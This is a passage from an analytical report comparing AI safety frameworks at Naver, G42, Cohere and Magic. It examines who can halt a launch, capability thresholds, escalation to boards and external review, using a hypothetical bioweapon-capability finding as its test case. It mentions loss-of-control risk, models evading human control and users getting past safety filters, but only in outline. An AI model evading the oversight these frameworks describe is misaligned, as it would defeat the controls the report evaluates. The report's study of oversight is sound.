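Some filtering is necessary, since the directors can't review every minor issue, but Naver doesn't say who sits on the working group or what makes an issue serious enough to raise. It also doesn't require the group to record what it held back, or give evaluators who disagree a way to bypass the group. Naver could have fixed most of this with little effort, for instance by sending the directors a list of the concerns the group decided not to raise. By comparison, Magic's engineers must notify the board directly, though only about coding scores.

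The part of the company that raised the concerns also had other goals. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Establishes AI Safety Research Organization Directly Under CEO Choi Su-yeon*, Naver set up the Future AI Center in January 2024 both to advance its AI technology and to make it safer. The centre reported to the chief executive, and its head, Ha Jung-woo, oversaw AI strategy with a team of about 100 people. Its warnings could reach the chief executive quickly, but its leaders would also have wanted Naver's models to succeed and might have hesitated to describe one as dangerous.

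### Which launches had to wait?

Both versions sort AI systems with a matrix, a small grid in which each cell lists what the company should do. The 2024 matrix classifies systems by whether they serve a general purpose or a special one, such as work with biochemical materials, and by whether their need for safety guardrails is low or high.

The matrix in version 2.0 sorts services instead. A service is in a "special domain" if it operates in an area where Korea's AI Basic Act classes AI as high-impact. Otherwise, it is in the general domain. Naver then considers how much the service could affect the people and values Naver wants to protect. In the general domain, it estimates that impact from how widely the service is used.

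The two sets of questions are different, so the cells correspond only roughly.

| Type of system or service | 2024 framework | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| General, lower risk | Deploy, then monitor | Set up safety measures, then respond to problems and improve after launch |
| General, higher risk | Withhold deployment until Naver takes additional safety measures | Set up suitable safety measures in advance |
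| Special, lower risk | Open only to authorised users | Set up suitable safety measures in advance |
| Special, higher risk | Do not deploy | Assess the impact before launch and keep evaluating safety afterwards |

Version 2.0 is slightly stricter about the least risky systems. In 2024 Naver could deploy such a system and then monitor it, but now the service team should set up some safety measures first.

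For riskier general systems, Naver has replaced "withhold deployment" with measures "in advance", which still implies that a team should do some work before launch. But the new cell omits the 2024 framework's condition that Naver should deploy a system only if its safeguards "have proven effective in mitigating risks". A team could therefore install a filter and launch the service before finding out whether the filter works.

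Naver used to let only authorised users access special systems with a lower need for guardrails. That was sensible for a tool that a qualified chemist needs but a stranger shouldn't have. The matrix in version 2.0 no longer requires this limit, though a service team might still choose to apply it.

The highest-risk cell changed the most. The instruction there was "Do not deploy AI systems", and it is now to conduct an impact assessment before launch and continue safety evaluations afterward. The cell doesn't include what the company should do if the assessment reveals a danger, and the instruction to continue evaluating after launch implies that the launch will happen.

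Version 2.0 provides for a safety evaluation outside the matrix, after which "we determine whether the service meets our safety standards". Naver doesn't publish these standards, and it doesn't specify who decides whether a service meets them or what happens to one that falls short, though presumably it wouldn't knowingly launch such a service.

The 2024 rule was weaker than its wording suggests. Naver described the systems in the "do not deploy" cell as cases that may exist "in theory". When it announced the framework, Naver said it would withhold any system needing extensive safety measures until further safeguards had reduced the risk enough, whatever the system was for, which means that even systems in the highest-risk cell would be delayed rather than banned. The matrix also has no test score or other measure that separates a low need for guardrails from a high one, so a manager could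 move a system out of either withholding cell by judging the need to be low.

Still, the 2024 rule mattered because it determined what happened if nobody acted. A system that Naver had placed in one of the withholding cells stayed unreleased until somebody showed that it was safe enough. Under version 2.0, a service with an equally serious problem can launch unless somebody intervenes. If the risk management committee didn't meet until a month after the planned launch date, the launch would wait for the committee under the 2024 rule, but under version 2.0 people might already be using the service by the time the committee discussed it.

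In 2025, METR found that Naver had conditions for halting release, presumably referring to the two cells that called for withholding it. Judging by the text of version 2.0 alone, Naver no longer has such conditions.

### Loss of control and the quarterly evaluations

The 2024 matrix covers misuse, such as someone using a model to develop biochemical weapons. Naver had a separate procedure for "loss of control", which it defined as AI systems causing "severe disempowerment of the human species". It aimed to evaluate frontier systems for this risk every three months, or sooner if a system's performance increased sixfold.

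A sixfold increase is hard to apply to ordinary test scores, since a model that already answers 40% of questions correctly can't improve sixfold. Naver suggests using the amount of computing used in training as an indicator instead. The extra evaluation would then be due when a new model used about six times as much computing as the last one. If computing grew sixfold every quarter, it would grow about 1,300-fold in a year, so the rule would matter mainly when Naver jumped to a much larger model in one step.

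The schedule may never have applied to Naver's own models. The framework divides AI into hyperscale, frontier and future systems, and only frontier systems have a regular evaluation cycle. The entry for hyperscale systems is "non-existent". Naver also describes itself in the document as the third in the world to build a "hyperscale" language model centred on one language, Korean. It may have meant the word as a general description, not as a reference to the lower category. But it doesn't say that its models are frontier systems either, so it could have skipped every quarterly evaluation without clearly breaking the framework.

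Naver also never specified what result would count as alarming or what would follow from one, so dropping the quarterly schedule in version 2.0 didn't remove an obligation to halt anything. But Naver no longer has a fixed date by which it must run evaluations, and outsiders can no longer ask what the last quarterly evaluation found. In version 2.0, Naver promises evaluations before and after launch but sets no interval between them.

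The loss-of-control category, which was half of the old framework, has gone too. Naver says it built version 2.0 on the misuse risks from 2024 and doesn't mention loss of control. The new classification has nine categories, which combine three groups to protect (users, members of society and the "AI service ecosystem") with three values (life and physical safety, economic value, and freedom from unjust discrimination). Help with a biological weapon would fall under the life and physical safety of members of society, although Naver no longer mentions such weapons by name. A model that escaped human control might belong there as well, but a team reviewing a shopping service is unlikely to think of that risk unprompted.

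Naver may have decided that human disempowerment had little to do with search and shopping. The timing is slightly awkward, because the company is also introducing agents, which it describes as systems that reason and act autonomously within the scope users delegate. But it promises to examine risks that need new definitions as its services change, so the category could return in some form.

Neither version specifies who could stop a training run. The evaluations for loss of control would have been the natural place for such a rule, since a company could run them before it had a product to launch, but Naver attached no consequence to them. Both matrices cover only systems or services that are being prepared for release to users. The board could presumably halt training under its general authority over the company, but neither version specifies when it should consider doing so.

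### The AI Safety Center

Naver describes its new governance structure as three layers. The first is the teams that run services and develop models, which follow the framework. The second contains the Chief Corporate Responsibility Officer, the risk management working group, and the AI Safety Center, which is part of the officer's organisation. The third is the board of directors, or its risk management committee, which makes the final decisions.

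Naver established the AI Safety Center in March 2026. Its position looks better than the Future AI Center's, because safety is its only job and it sits outside the teams that build the products. A delayed launch shouldn't count as a failure for a corporate responsibility office, or at least not as much as it would for a product team. Naver says the centre "maintains its independence", but doesn't explain what protects that independence or say who can dismiss the centre's head.

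But Naver describes the centre's work as guidance, support and training. The centre has no stated power to delay a launch. Service teams are supposed to implement the framework "in accordance with the guidance" of the centre, which could mean they must follow that guidance, but Naver doesn't say what happens if a team refuses.

The route to the board has also become less clear. In 2024 Naver explained that the working group chose which issues to raise with the board. The group still exists in version 2.0, but Naver no longer describes how it works, so it may or may not still make that choice. If it does, the executive whose staff investigate a problem would also lead the group that decides whether the directors hear about it. That executive is probably more detached than a product manager, but the directors would still depend on one person's organisation for bad news. Neither version gives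 internal audit a role in checking what that organisation leaves out.

The service teams and the centre work together through the CHEC 2.0 process, short for Consultation on Human-centered AI's Ethics and Safety Considerations. Naver introduced the first CHEC in 2022 so that teams could check their services against its AI ethics principles. The new version adds safety and runs from planning a service to evaluating it after launch.

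Consulting the centre from the planning stage has a practical advantage over a single review at the end. If the centre objects to a design during planning, the team can change it more easily than it could two weeks before launch, when everyone has a reason to resist. The weakness is that Naver doesn't describe the centre's agreement as a condition of launch, so a team could consult the centre, disagree with it and carry on, unless someone took the dispute to a higher level.

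### Why did Naver move from models to services?

Lee (2026), in *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework… Expands Scrutiny to Include Users and Services*, reports how Song Dae-seop, Naver's AI safety policy leader, explained the overhaul at a forum in Seoul. Song said the problem had grown from making one model safe to safely combining various models in services for tens of millions of people. Naver's framework adds that generative AI services in 2024 typically used one large language model for every request, and that services combining large and small models, some from outside the company, have since become more common. It also mentions that the AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026.

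Services are worth reviewing because a model that recommends shoes may need much stricter limits when it answers questions about medicines. Models can also be riskier in combination, for example if one refuses a harmful request and the service passes it to another that doesn't. When Naver uses another company's model, it can't control the training, but it can decide whether to offer the model to its users.

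However, it doesn't explain why Naver dropped the instructions to withhold deployment. A company can withhold a service as well as a model, so Naver could have kept all four old instructions and applied them to services.

Naver's *AI Safety Framework (ASF)* (2024) already covered more than models. Its Korean text defines AI systems as including both AI models and AI services, and its matrix took account of what a system was for. The 2026 change was therefore partly one of emphasis, and Naver could have added the new material on combined models without removing anything.

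Reviewing services can also miss dangers in the model itself, which matter because anyone who steals or downloads the weights gets the model without the service's filters. And if one model runs several services, each team may examine only its own. The shopping team would have no reason to test for help with weapons, and the search team might assume that somebody else had done it. The AI Safety Center is supposed to manage safety "from the model to the service", so it could catch such a problem, but the matrix has no separate rating for models.

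### Is the 2024 framework still in force?

Naver hasn't said that it withdrew the 2024 framework, which was still on its website in August 2026. Version 2.0 most likely replaced it. Naver now calls the old document "ASF Beta", and in software a beta is a trial version that the finished product replaces. Naver also says that version 2.0 "has advanced" the existing governance structure into the new layers, and Lee describes the new framework as an updated version of the old one.

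The copy on the website complicates this a little, because it has the original date of June 2024 but its cover names the AI Safety Center as the manager, and the centre didn't exist until March 2026. Somebody at Naver must have edited the document in 2026 and chosen to keep it online. A web version on the site of Naver's CLOVA AI brand (Naver, 2024) was also still available in late July 2026.

However, whoever changed the cover left the Future AI Center in the description of how decisions reach the board. Naver would probably have corrected that if it expected its staff to follow the document. It seems more likely that the company keeps the old framework as a record.

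The two documents could be read together, with the 2024 rules still applying to models and the 2026 rules to services. The instruction not to deploy would then still apply to the most dangerous models. But Naver hasn't described such a division, and since the Korean definition covers services too, the same service could fall under both documents and be subject to conflicting instructions. For now, an employee who wanted to stop a launch could cite the 2024 matrix, and a manager could object that the matrix was only part of the beta version.

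### The biological result at Naver

Naver might never find out that a model helps with biological weapons, because neither version of its framework mentions a test for this. The datasets named in the 2024 version, SQuARe, KoSBi and KoBBQ, come from Naver's research on Korean culture and society. Suppose, though, that an evaluator runs such a test two weeks before launch and finds that a general-purpose assistant gives a novice substantial help.

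Under the 2024 framework, the evaluator would take the result to the Future AI Center, and the working group would decide whether to tell the board. The evaluator would have a strong argument, because Naver used biochemical weaponisation as its example of a special use and promised to keep such capabilities out of general-purpose systems. If the company accepted that the need for guardrails was high, it would have to withhold the assistant until it had safeguards that worked. Two weeks probably isn't long enough to show that the safeguards work, so Naver would have to delay the launch even if the board never met.

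Someone who wanted to keep the launch date would do best to dispute the rating. They could say that the assistant already refused most such requests and needed few further guardrails. The framework has no measure that could disprove this. If the working group agreed, the assistant could launch with monitoring afterwards, and the directors might not hear about the result.

Under version 2.0, the evaluator could go to the AI Safety Center, which would probably be more sympathetic. But unless Korean law treated an all-purpose assistant as high-impact, it would most likely count as a general service with broad use, for which the matrix requires suitable safety measures in advance. The service team could add a filter that blocks questions about dangerous pathogens and launch on schedule. This would satisfy the matrix even if a determined user could get past the filter.

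If the assistant did belong to a special domain, Naver would have to assess its impact before launch. The biological result should appear in that assessment and would be hard to ignore. Someone would still have to decide to delay the launch, because the matrix doesn't delay it automatically. The AI Safety Center could object, and the Chief Corporate Responsibility Officer could take the objection to the board, which has the authority to stop the release. All of this would have to happen within two weeks, but Naver sets no deadline for any of these steps and doesn't require the launch to wait for the outcome.

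The outcome would therefore depend mainly on the officer. A determined officer could probably stop the launch under either version, but a less determined one would find it easier to let the launch go ahead under version 2.0, because nobody could point to a cell with an instruction to withhold it.

### Has anyone at Naver used these powers?

The one named case of the new process in use is AI Tab, an AI service Naver unveiled in June 2026. Lee reports that Naver applied CHEC 2.0 to it and said it had reviewed safety at every stage from design to launch. Naver unveiled AI Tab before it published version 2.0, so it had apparently started using the process before announcing it. That's a good sign, but the report doesn't mention what the reviewers tested, whether they found a problem or whether the AI Safety Center asked for any changes, so it's unclear how thorough the review was.

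Neither framework mentions a case in which the board or its risk management committee considered an AI safety matter. Naver's 2024 announcement and Lee's report don't mention one either. The committee may have considered several, since policy documents don't usually describe particular meetings. Naver says it regularly shares its safety activities through publications such as the "NAVER AI Safety Progress Report", which would be an obvious place for this information, but no report with that title appears to be public.

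Naver has published this sort of record for a different body. AI Matters' *Naver Releases Annual Report on AI Safety and Commerce Improvements* describes the second annual report of the company's Self-Regulation Committee, which works to protect users and business partners and has regularly examined AI. The report covers seven meetings since September 2023. Neither framework includes this committee in the route to the board, so the committee's meetings don't show that the directors have discussed AI risks. But Naver could publish the same basic facts about the risk management committee, including how many AI launches it considered and how many it delayed, without revealing anything dangerous.

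## What can G42's Frontier AI Governance Board stop?

Judging by the passages METR quotes from G42's framework, the Frontier AI Governance Board can't stop anything on its own authority. It oversees, reviews, investigates and reports to more senior executives. The framework does require G42 to restrict a release or pause a model's development in some circumstances. These requirements are firmer than any in Cohere's framework or Naver's current one, but G42 doesn't say who carries them out.

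In October 2025, G42 described a different set of bodies. One of them, a committee with a name similar to the Governance Board's, seems to have taken over the Board's work and can apparently block a project.

### Four executives

When G42 (2025) announced its framework on 6 February 2025, it named the Governance Board's four members. They are Andrew Jackson, the Chief Responsible AI Officer, who leads the board; Adele O'Herlihy, the Head of Responsible AI; Alexander Trafton, who runs technology risk; and Martin Edelman, the group's general counsel. The framework itself lists only their posts, so anyone who succeeds them in those posts presumably joins the board.

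G42 wrote in the announcement that the framework established "independent governance mechanisms". It didn't specifically call the Governance Board independent, and may have meant the audits it promised at the same time. All four board members hold posts at G42, so if it did mean the board, the board can at most be independent of the teams that build and sell the models.

A general counsel and a head of technology risk fit that description fairly well, but Jackson fits it badly because he was also chief executive of Inception, one of the group's AI companies. If Inception wanted to launch a model, he would be leading the review while running the company. G42's suite of safety tests was also at Inception, so he might have been responsible for much of the evidence.

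O'Herlihy's title suggests that she reported to Jackson, in which case she would find it hard to vote against him. Trafton and Edelman could still object, but that would split the board two against two. The quoted passages have no rule for breaking a tie, and they don't require a member with a conflict of interest to stand aside.

Executives have some advantages as reviewers because they know the models and can meet the same afternoon, whereas outside directors might not meet until the next quarter. But someone who doesn't gain from the launch needs to oversee their review, and the Governance Board reports serious problems to G42's Executive Leadership Committee, which, judging by its name, also consists of executives.

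### Oversight without a veto

The framework gives the Governance Board four main duties:

- It ensures that G42 has designed the framework appropriately and implements it effectively, and it proposes updates.
- It routinely reviews G42's most capable models for compliance.
- It investigates reports of possible non-compliance and escalates "material" cases to the Executive Leadership Committee.
- It prepares a plan for responding to non-compliance.

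None of these duties is a power to halt training or block a release. G42 says the list isn't exhaustive, and a generous reading of the first duty could include such a power. The framework sometimes requires a pause, so a board that must ensure the framework is implemented could perhaps order one.

The duty to escalate makes this reading less likely, though. If the Governance Board could stop a launch that broke the rules, it would have less need to send serious breaches to another committee. More likely, the board identifies the breach and the Executive Leadership Committee decides what to do. The quoted passages set no deadline for that committee's decision and don't require it to give reasons. The Governance Board also decides which breaches count as material, so, like Naver's working group, it can keep a problem from the people with the power to act.

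### From a test score to a pause

G42 begins with preliminary tests, using public benchmarks and some of its own. If a G42 model scores lower on the relevant public benchmarks than another organisation's model that evaluators have found to be "definitively below" a danger threshold, G42 presumes that its own model is below the threshold too. Suppose another company's model scores 60% on a biology benchmark and thorough testing shows that it is safe in this respect. A G42 model that scores 55% then needs no in-depth test. (These scores are invented.)

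This rule saves a company behind the leaders from repeating expensive work. It doesn't loosen as competitors improve, because a competitor's model that might be dangerous can't serve as the comparison. But benchmark questions mostly measure knowledge, and a model could know slightly less biology than the comparison model and still be better at guiding a beginner through practical work. G42 also doesn't say whether contrary evidence would override the presumption.

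If the preliminary tests can't rule out a dangerous capability, G42 studies it in depth. Its evaluators use better prompts, extra training and software tools to draw out what the model can do, and they may test an Arabic or Hindi model in its own language. Magic's policy has no comparable commitment.

The in-depth tests show whether the model has reached a "Frontier Capability Threshold". A model reaches the biological threshold if it enables someone with only introductory biology experience to develop a weapon, or if it helps to design new weapons with much greater potential for damage. It reaches the cyber threshold if it automates powerful attacks in a way that could cause critical damage.

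In the online summary of its framework, G42 lists autonomous operation and advanced manipulation only as possible future additions. For now, a model that could evade human control would cross a threshold only if it was also dangerous in biology or hacking. In the announcement, however, G42 had promised thresholds for "autonomous decision-making risks", and The National's *Abu Dhabi's G42 launches new AI safety framework amid global concern* (2025) mentioned autonomous operations among the areas that G42 would analyse.

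Once a model reaches a threshold, it needs stronger safeguards. G42 has four levels of protection against misuse, called Deployment Mitigation Levels, and four against theft, called Security Mitigation Levels.

| Level | Protection against misuse | Protection against theft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No new measures | No new measures; the model may be suitable for open-source release |
| 2 | Even a determined person can't reliably get weapons advice or automate powerful cyberattacks | A malicious person or organisation is highly unlikely to obtain the weights |
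| 3 | Safeguards resist sophisticated attempts at misuse | Security resists concerted attempts with state support |
| 4 | Safeguards resist concerted attempts with state support | Security resists concerted attempts with state support |

G42 describes security levels 3 and 4, the top two, in almost the same words, so a company that had reached level 3 could reasonably claim level 4. Levels 1 and 2 differ more clearly. G42 mentions open-source release only at level 1, so a model that needs level 2 presumably shouldn't be published for download. Cohere's framework doesn't limit publication in this way.

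The strongest part of the framework is that it makes the consequences of missing a required level mandatory. If G42 can't achieve the necessary protection against misuse, the model's deployment "must be restricted". If it can't achieve the necessary security, "further capabilities development of the model must be paused".

The word "restricted" is broader. METR counts this as a condition for halting release, but G42 could restrict a model either by withholding it entirely or by selling it to twenty customers instead of two hundred. G42's own announcement supports the weaker reading, since it says the company will add safeguards, modify the system's behaviour "or limit deployment" as a model approaches a threshold.

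Under the quoted wording, the security rule stops further development of the model but doesn't restrict its release, so G42 could pause development and go on selling access to it. Yet G42 designed the protections against misuse on the assumption that nobody has breached its development environment, which is doubtful if security is inadequate.

The pause also applies to "the model", so a team could argue that a new model trained from scratch isn't covered. The misuse levels apply to products that G42 deploys externally. G42 is a group of companies, and it doesn't say whether a model that one of them supplies to another counts as deployed externally.

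G42 has also not yet defined its higher thresholds. When a model reaches a current threshold, the company will define a more advanced one that requires stronger measures, such as level 3. The Governance Board proposes the change and the Executive Leadership Committee approves it. If a model went well past the first threshold in a single training run, the executives would therefore be writing the next rule after the model was trained, knowing what G42 would have to give up under each version.

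### Did a committee replace the Governance Board?

G42's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025), published eight months after the announcement, does not mention the Governance Board. It instead describes a "Frontier AI Governance & Sensitive Use Case Committee", which evaluates and approves uses of AI that are sensitive, high-risk or based on frontier models.

G42 doesn't say that this frontier committee replaced the Governance Board, but it very probably did. In February G42 wrote that the board oversees "model compliance, safety protocols, and incident response", and in October it used the same words for the committee. However, G42 doesn't seem to have updated the framework to reflect the change. METR's December 2025 edition still quotes the passage about the board and its four posts. In May 2026 G42's download page offered the framework with no version number or mention of a revision.

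G42 doesn't name the frontier committee's members or their posts. Jackson and his three colleagues may all have moved to it, or G42 may have added people from outside. Outsiders knew less about the membership in October than in February.

G42 also doesn't state whom the committee reports to. The highest of the new bodies is the Responsible AI Executive Council, which oversees roles and their "reporting lines" to the council, so the committee presumably answers to it. The council gets its authority from the group's chief executive, Peng Xiao, and reports to G42's board of directors on roles, reporting lines and incentives for raising concerns. The quoted parts of the framework don't provide for any reporting to the directors, but the council's reports might not mention any particular model.

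The frontier committee has more power on paper than the Governance Board had. Before development starts, it reviews a risk assessment of any frontier project. If it finds the risk too high and the team can't reduce it, "the project does not proceed". Before launch, the relevant committee must ensure that the team has adequately mitigated the risks. The team can go ahead only after a satisfactory assessment, so a model stays unreleased by default, as under Naver's 2024 rule.

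Neither review takes place while a model is training. In extreme cases, a separate Review Committee can "halt AI projects", which could include a training run. G42 says this committee is independent and has no conflicts of interest with any team in the group, but doesn't explain how it guarantees this or who the members are. It's also slightly unclear whether the Review Committee could halt work on a frontier model, because it passes the early risk assessments of such models to the frontier committee.

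G42 says that its Responsible AI team, which runs the process from day to day, is responsible for signing off on projects, and that the two committees "inform" the team of their assessments. This could mean that the committees only advise. But G42 also has a rule that a project with unacceptable risk doesn't proceed, so a better reading is that a frontier model needs both the committee's approval and the team's signature, and either could stop it. G42 doesn't say who would settle a dispute over the two readings.

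G42 can also grant a business leader a temporary exception to its Responsible AI Policy. It lists the safety framework and the frontier committee among the initiatives that put this policy into practice, so an exception might conceivably cover a frontier launch. The leader must request the exception before departing from the policy, and the company assigns someone to restore compliance when it expires. But G42 doesn't rule out exceptions for severe risks, or say that the frontier committee must agree to them.

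### Reporting a breach

Under the framework, a staff member who thinks a team has broken the rules can rely on the Governance Board to investigate. This works less well if the complaint is about Inception or one of the board's own decisions.

By October 2025 the company also had G42 Voice, an anonymous hotline managed by an outside firm. Staff, business partners and others can use it to raise concerns about the development or deployment of AI, and G42 has a policy against retaliation. An outside operator is better than reporting to a manager because an evaluator can report a problem without first having to trust anyone at G42. But the firm must still pass the concern to somebody at G42, and the company doesn't say who.

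The duty to investigate has also become less clear. G42 assigns the frontier committee to verify compliance and respond to incidents, but doesn't mention investigating reports from staff. The Review Committee does investigate reported concerns, but G42 describes this work as covering systems "already in deployment". If someone complained about a model two weeks before launch, one of the committees would probably take the complaint, but neither has a stated duty to investigate it before the launch date, and a report doesn't suspend the launch.

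### What did G42 deliver in the first year?

G42 set a timetable with three phases. The first allowed six months for governance structures, basic security and definitions of dangerous capabilities. The second allowed another six months for expanding safeguards, monitoring and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The third is continuous improvement and has no end date. Counting from the announcement, the first phase ended in August 2025 and the second in February 2026.

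G42 had completed part of the first phase by the day it published the framework, having named the Governance Board and defined the biological and cyber thresholds. It also launched the X-Risks Leaderboard, a public platform that scores models on cybersecurity, chemical and biological risks. However, METR's excerpts describe the thresholds in words rather than scores, so a reader can't tell which leaderboard result would require stronger safeguards.

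The rest of the governance structure seems to have been late. In October 2025, two months after the first phase should have ended, G42 wrote that the Executive Council had its terms of reference and was "ready to actively engage", which suggests it hadn't yet done much. The company described its repository of all models under development as "newly established". The Governance Board needs such a list to oversee every frontier model, but it may not have had a complete one in its first months.

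The second phase was under way by then. G42 required both automated and manual red-teaming and was "implementing" continuous monitoring. It said its tests of language models under complex and adversarial conditions were still developing. The Transparency Report can't show whether G42 finished this work by February 2026, because it came out four months earlier.

The report was one of the things G42 had promised, and the next annual edition would be due around October 2026. G42's announcement said the company would share "key safety insights and risk assessments", but the first edition contains much more about process than about results. For example, it says that 92% of full-time employees had completed basic training in AI risks and ethics, but it includes no results from biological or cyber tests of G42's models. It also still described the external governance audits in the future tense.

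There is also no decision on record. G42 doesn't say in the report how many models either committee reviewed, or whether either one refused or delayed a project. It doesn't identify any model as a frontier model or as having reached a threshold. The only general-purpose language model it discusses by name is JAIS, an Arabic model to which an Emirati training programme had contributed 14 billion tokens (pieces of text). G42 doesn't indicate whether the Governance Board or its successor reviewed JAIS.

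G42's preliminary tests may have exempted all its models so far from in-depth evaluation and higher safeguards. That would be the case if each model scored below a competitor's model that evaluators had found safe. The Governance Board would then have had no threshold result to consider. This would be acceptable, and G42 could with little effort show that it happened by publishing each new model's benchmark scores and naming the competitor's model it used for comparison.

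### The novice and the weapon

The hypothetical biological result fits G42's framework better than the other three companies' frameworks because it closely matches G42's biological threshold. At G42, the result would also be more likely to come from someone outside the product team, since the company says that independent teams test frontier models before launch.

The evaluator could take the result to the Responsible AI team directly or through one of the "ambassadors" whom each business unit appoints to deal with such concerns. Going directly would be wiser, because the managers who appoint the ambassador may also be waiting for the launch.

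Someone who wanted to keep the launch date would probably cite the benchmarks first. If the model had scored below a competitor's safe model, they could say that G42 presumes it is below the threshold. The evaluator could answer that a presumption is only a starting point and that a direct test is better evidence. This seems clearly right, but G42 hasn't written it down, so the evaluator would have to win the argument as the launch approached.

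If the evaluator won, the model would need level 2 protection, which means even a determined person can't reliably get weapons advice from it. As at Magic and Naver, two weeks probably wouldn't be long enough to show that a new filter works, so G42 would have to restrict the release. A determined manager might propose selling the model only to known companies, which could satisfy the rule but still give thousands of their employees access to it.

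Training would stop only if security was inadequate. If G42 already had level 2 security, the team could keep improving the model while working on the filter, and those improvements might make the model more dangerous.

Under the February 2025 arrangement, the Governance Board would review all this and, if the team insisted on launching, report a breach to the Executive Leadership Committee. The model could launch before that committee met. Under the October arrangement, the team would need the frontier committee's approval, which the committee could withhold if it was unsure. The model would stay off the market until the team persuaded the committee's members or someone senior enough to overrule them.

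## What do outsiders review, and can they block anything?

As far as the public record shows, no outsider can stop a training run or a release at any of the four companies. Cohere comes closest, because independent specialists try to break into its software before each major release and the company fixes what they find. G42 made the most ambitious promise, an annual external review of whether it follows its framework, but it hadn't reported completing one by October 2025.

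Companies use "external review" to mean different things. An outsider might comment on a draft framework, test the company's security, test a model for dangerous capabilities, audit whether the company followed its own rules, or approve a release. Comments on a draft restrict a company least, because it can ignore them. None of the four companies gives outsiders the power to approve a release, which would be the strongest restriction.

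### Comments on a draft

G42 wrote its framework with help from METR and SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on AI risk management and rates developers' frameworks. G42 describes months of intensive work with both after the Seoul summit. Cohere ends its framework by thanking researchers at two non-profits for their feedback: the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group in Washington, and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute that studies how AI affects society.

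Reviewers like these read a framework's text, usually before the company has had to apply it to a difficult decision. Neither company says whether it paid them, what they criticised or which suggestions it adopted. It is therefore unclear whether the researchers who read Cohere's draft objected to its rule of "no significant regressions". Cohere thanks them, but that doesn't imply they approved the final version.

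Good advice can still improve a framework a lot. G42's framework defines thresholds and uses "must" in two sentences. METR and SaferAI plausibly pushed for both, although G42 might have written them anyway. But the advisers' influence seems to have ended with publication. G42 later described a different set of committees without saying whether it had consulted either adviser. Both organisations also publish comparisons of safety frameworks, so their assessments of G42's text aren't fully independent. This matters little when METR simply quotes the text, but more when an assessment has to judge its quality.

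Magic ties outside advice to later changes to its coding threshold or benchmarks, which is better than a general promise to consult. It also commits, in a passage METR quotes, to developing its dangerous-capability tests "based on input from relevant experts". In both cases, Magic would choose the advisers and could reject their advice.

### Security testing

Before "major" releases, Cohere hires specialists to run a penetration test, in which they attack its containers as a criminal would and report the weaknesses. A container is a package holding a model and the software it needs to run on a customer's machines. Cohere says this testing, together with fixing the flaws, is meant to ensure that models are "secure enough to launch". A serious flaw should therefore delay a release until Cohere has repaired it.

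Of the four companies, only Cohere gives outside testing a fixed place before a launch, but it controls most of the process. It decides which releases count as major, chooses the testers and judges whether a fix is adequate. It presumably pays the testers too, as is normal for this work. The framework doesn't name the firms or promise to publish their reports, though a large customer could presumably ask to see one before signing a contract.

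The bigger limitation is that the testers check whether an attacker can get in and have no reason to examine what the model would do for an authorized user. In the hypothetical biological-weapons case, the penetration test could find no problems and the launch could go ahead. The test also does little for an open release such as Command A+, because Cohere has already put the weights online.

Cohere also pays outsiders who report security flaws through its bug bounty programme, and its disclosure policy protects researchers who look for flaws by legitimate means. These outsiders are more independent than hired testers in one respect, because they decide for themselves to take part. But they mostly see products that customers already have, and Cohere describes the programme as a way to improve AI security. The framework doesn't specify whether Cohere would pay somebody who got a model to explain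 a dangerous procedure.

G42 includes red-teaming and simulated attacks in its summary of the second of its four levels of protection against theft, but doesn't say there whether outsiders or its own staff would carry them out. Naver doesn't mention outside security testing in version 2.0 of its framework.

### Tests for dangerous capabilities

Here the outsider tries to find out what a model could help someone do, and the result depends heavily on access. METR points out that a model trained to refuse harmful requests may still have the dangerous knowledge, which a user could later reach with a cleverer prompt. An outside tester who gets only the finished product, with its filters on, might see mostly refusals and learn little about what the model can do. A more serious test would include a version that doesn't refuse, and enough time to try extra training and tools. The four companies don't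 appear to promise outsiders any of this, or the right to publish an alarming result if the company objects.

Cohere says its red-teaming exercises "may include" independent parties such as NIST and Humane Intelligence, but it does not commit to inviting either of them. NIST is the US government's standards agency, which also houses a centre for testing AI models, and Humane Intelligence is a non-profit that organises red-teaming events. The exercises are based on realistic uses of Cohere's models, so an invited tester would more likely look for insecure code or abusive text than for help with weapons.

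A bad result from such an exercise could count against a launch at Cohere, which applies its regression rule to red-teaming too, but only if the new model gave in to harmful requests much more often than the last one.

Outside advisers may help with Magic's coding tests, so they might see the first sign that a model has become powerful. But the passages METR quotes don't give them the right to directly contact Magic's directors.

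Naver says in version 2.0 that it seeks advice from "independent external experts" on safety evaluations and important decisions. It doesn't say who the experts are, what they see, whether they can speak to the board, whether it pays them or whether it would publish their advice. The arrangement could be useful if the experts saw the raw results and had access to the board. Its stated purpose is to "enhance the credibility of our governance", but an expert's name could add credibility to a decision even if the expert had little effect on it.

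G42's staff carry out its risk analysis with contributions from outside AI safety experts, according to The National. In its Transparency Report, G42 says that independent assessments, including third-party red-teaming, "play a vital role" in finding risks early, but it doesn't name a tester or report a result. G42 lists external red-teaming among the pledges it made by signing the Seoul commitments. The other three companies signed the same text, so they presumably made the same pledge.

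The report's case study on G42's role in "independent AI evaluation" describes tests that G42 and its companies built. One, made by M42, evaluates medical language models. Another, AraGen, ranks models on Arabic writing tasks using a scoring method that G42 developed internally. These tests are useful, particularly in Arabic, which has fewer good tests than English. But an outside review of G42 would require someone other than G42 to evaluate its models.

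Government AI institutes could make better testers than hired firms because their income doesn't depend on pleasing the company. Some of the four companies do have contact with them:

- Cohere says it cooperates with international AI safety institutes, for example by submitting its "public models" for benchmarks and red-teaming exercises. A public model has already been released, so a bad result would come too late to stop the launch.
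- Naver lists South Korea's AI Safety Institute and the Telecommunications Technology Association, a Korean standards body, among its partners. It describes the purpose as taking part in global discussions and sharing experience, and it doesn't mention handing over a model.
- G42 says only that it collaborates with "regulatory bodies", along with academics and industry experts.

Neither these statements nor METR's excerpts from Magic's policy describe a government institute testing a particular model before its release. Such tests may have happened, since institutes and companies sometimes keep them confidential. But no framework requires its company to submit a model for testing, wait for the result or act on it.

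### Did the company follow its own rules?

Auditing compliance is easier than testing for dangerous capabilities. The auditor checks whether the company ran the tests it promised, applied the right threshold and got the right person's approval, and doesn't have to decide whether a model could help make a weapon. Most of the evidence is in records, which the company has to open to the auditor.

An annual audit usually comes too late to stop a launch, but it may discourage managers from ignoring a test result, since they know an outsider will later read the file. This works much less well if the auditor's report goes only to those managers' superiors.

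G42 is the only one of the four companies known to have promised external reviews of its compliance. In February 2025 it said it would carry out internal governance audits and "engage in annual external reviews to ensure compliance". Counting from that announcement, the first external review was due by February 2026.

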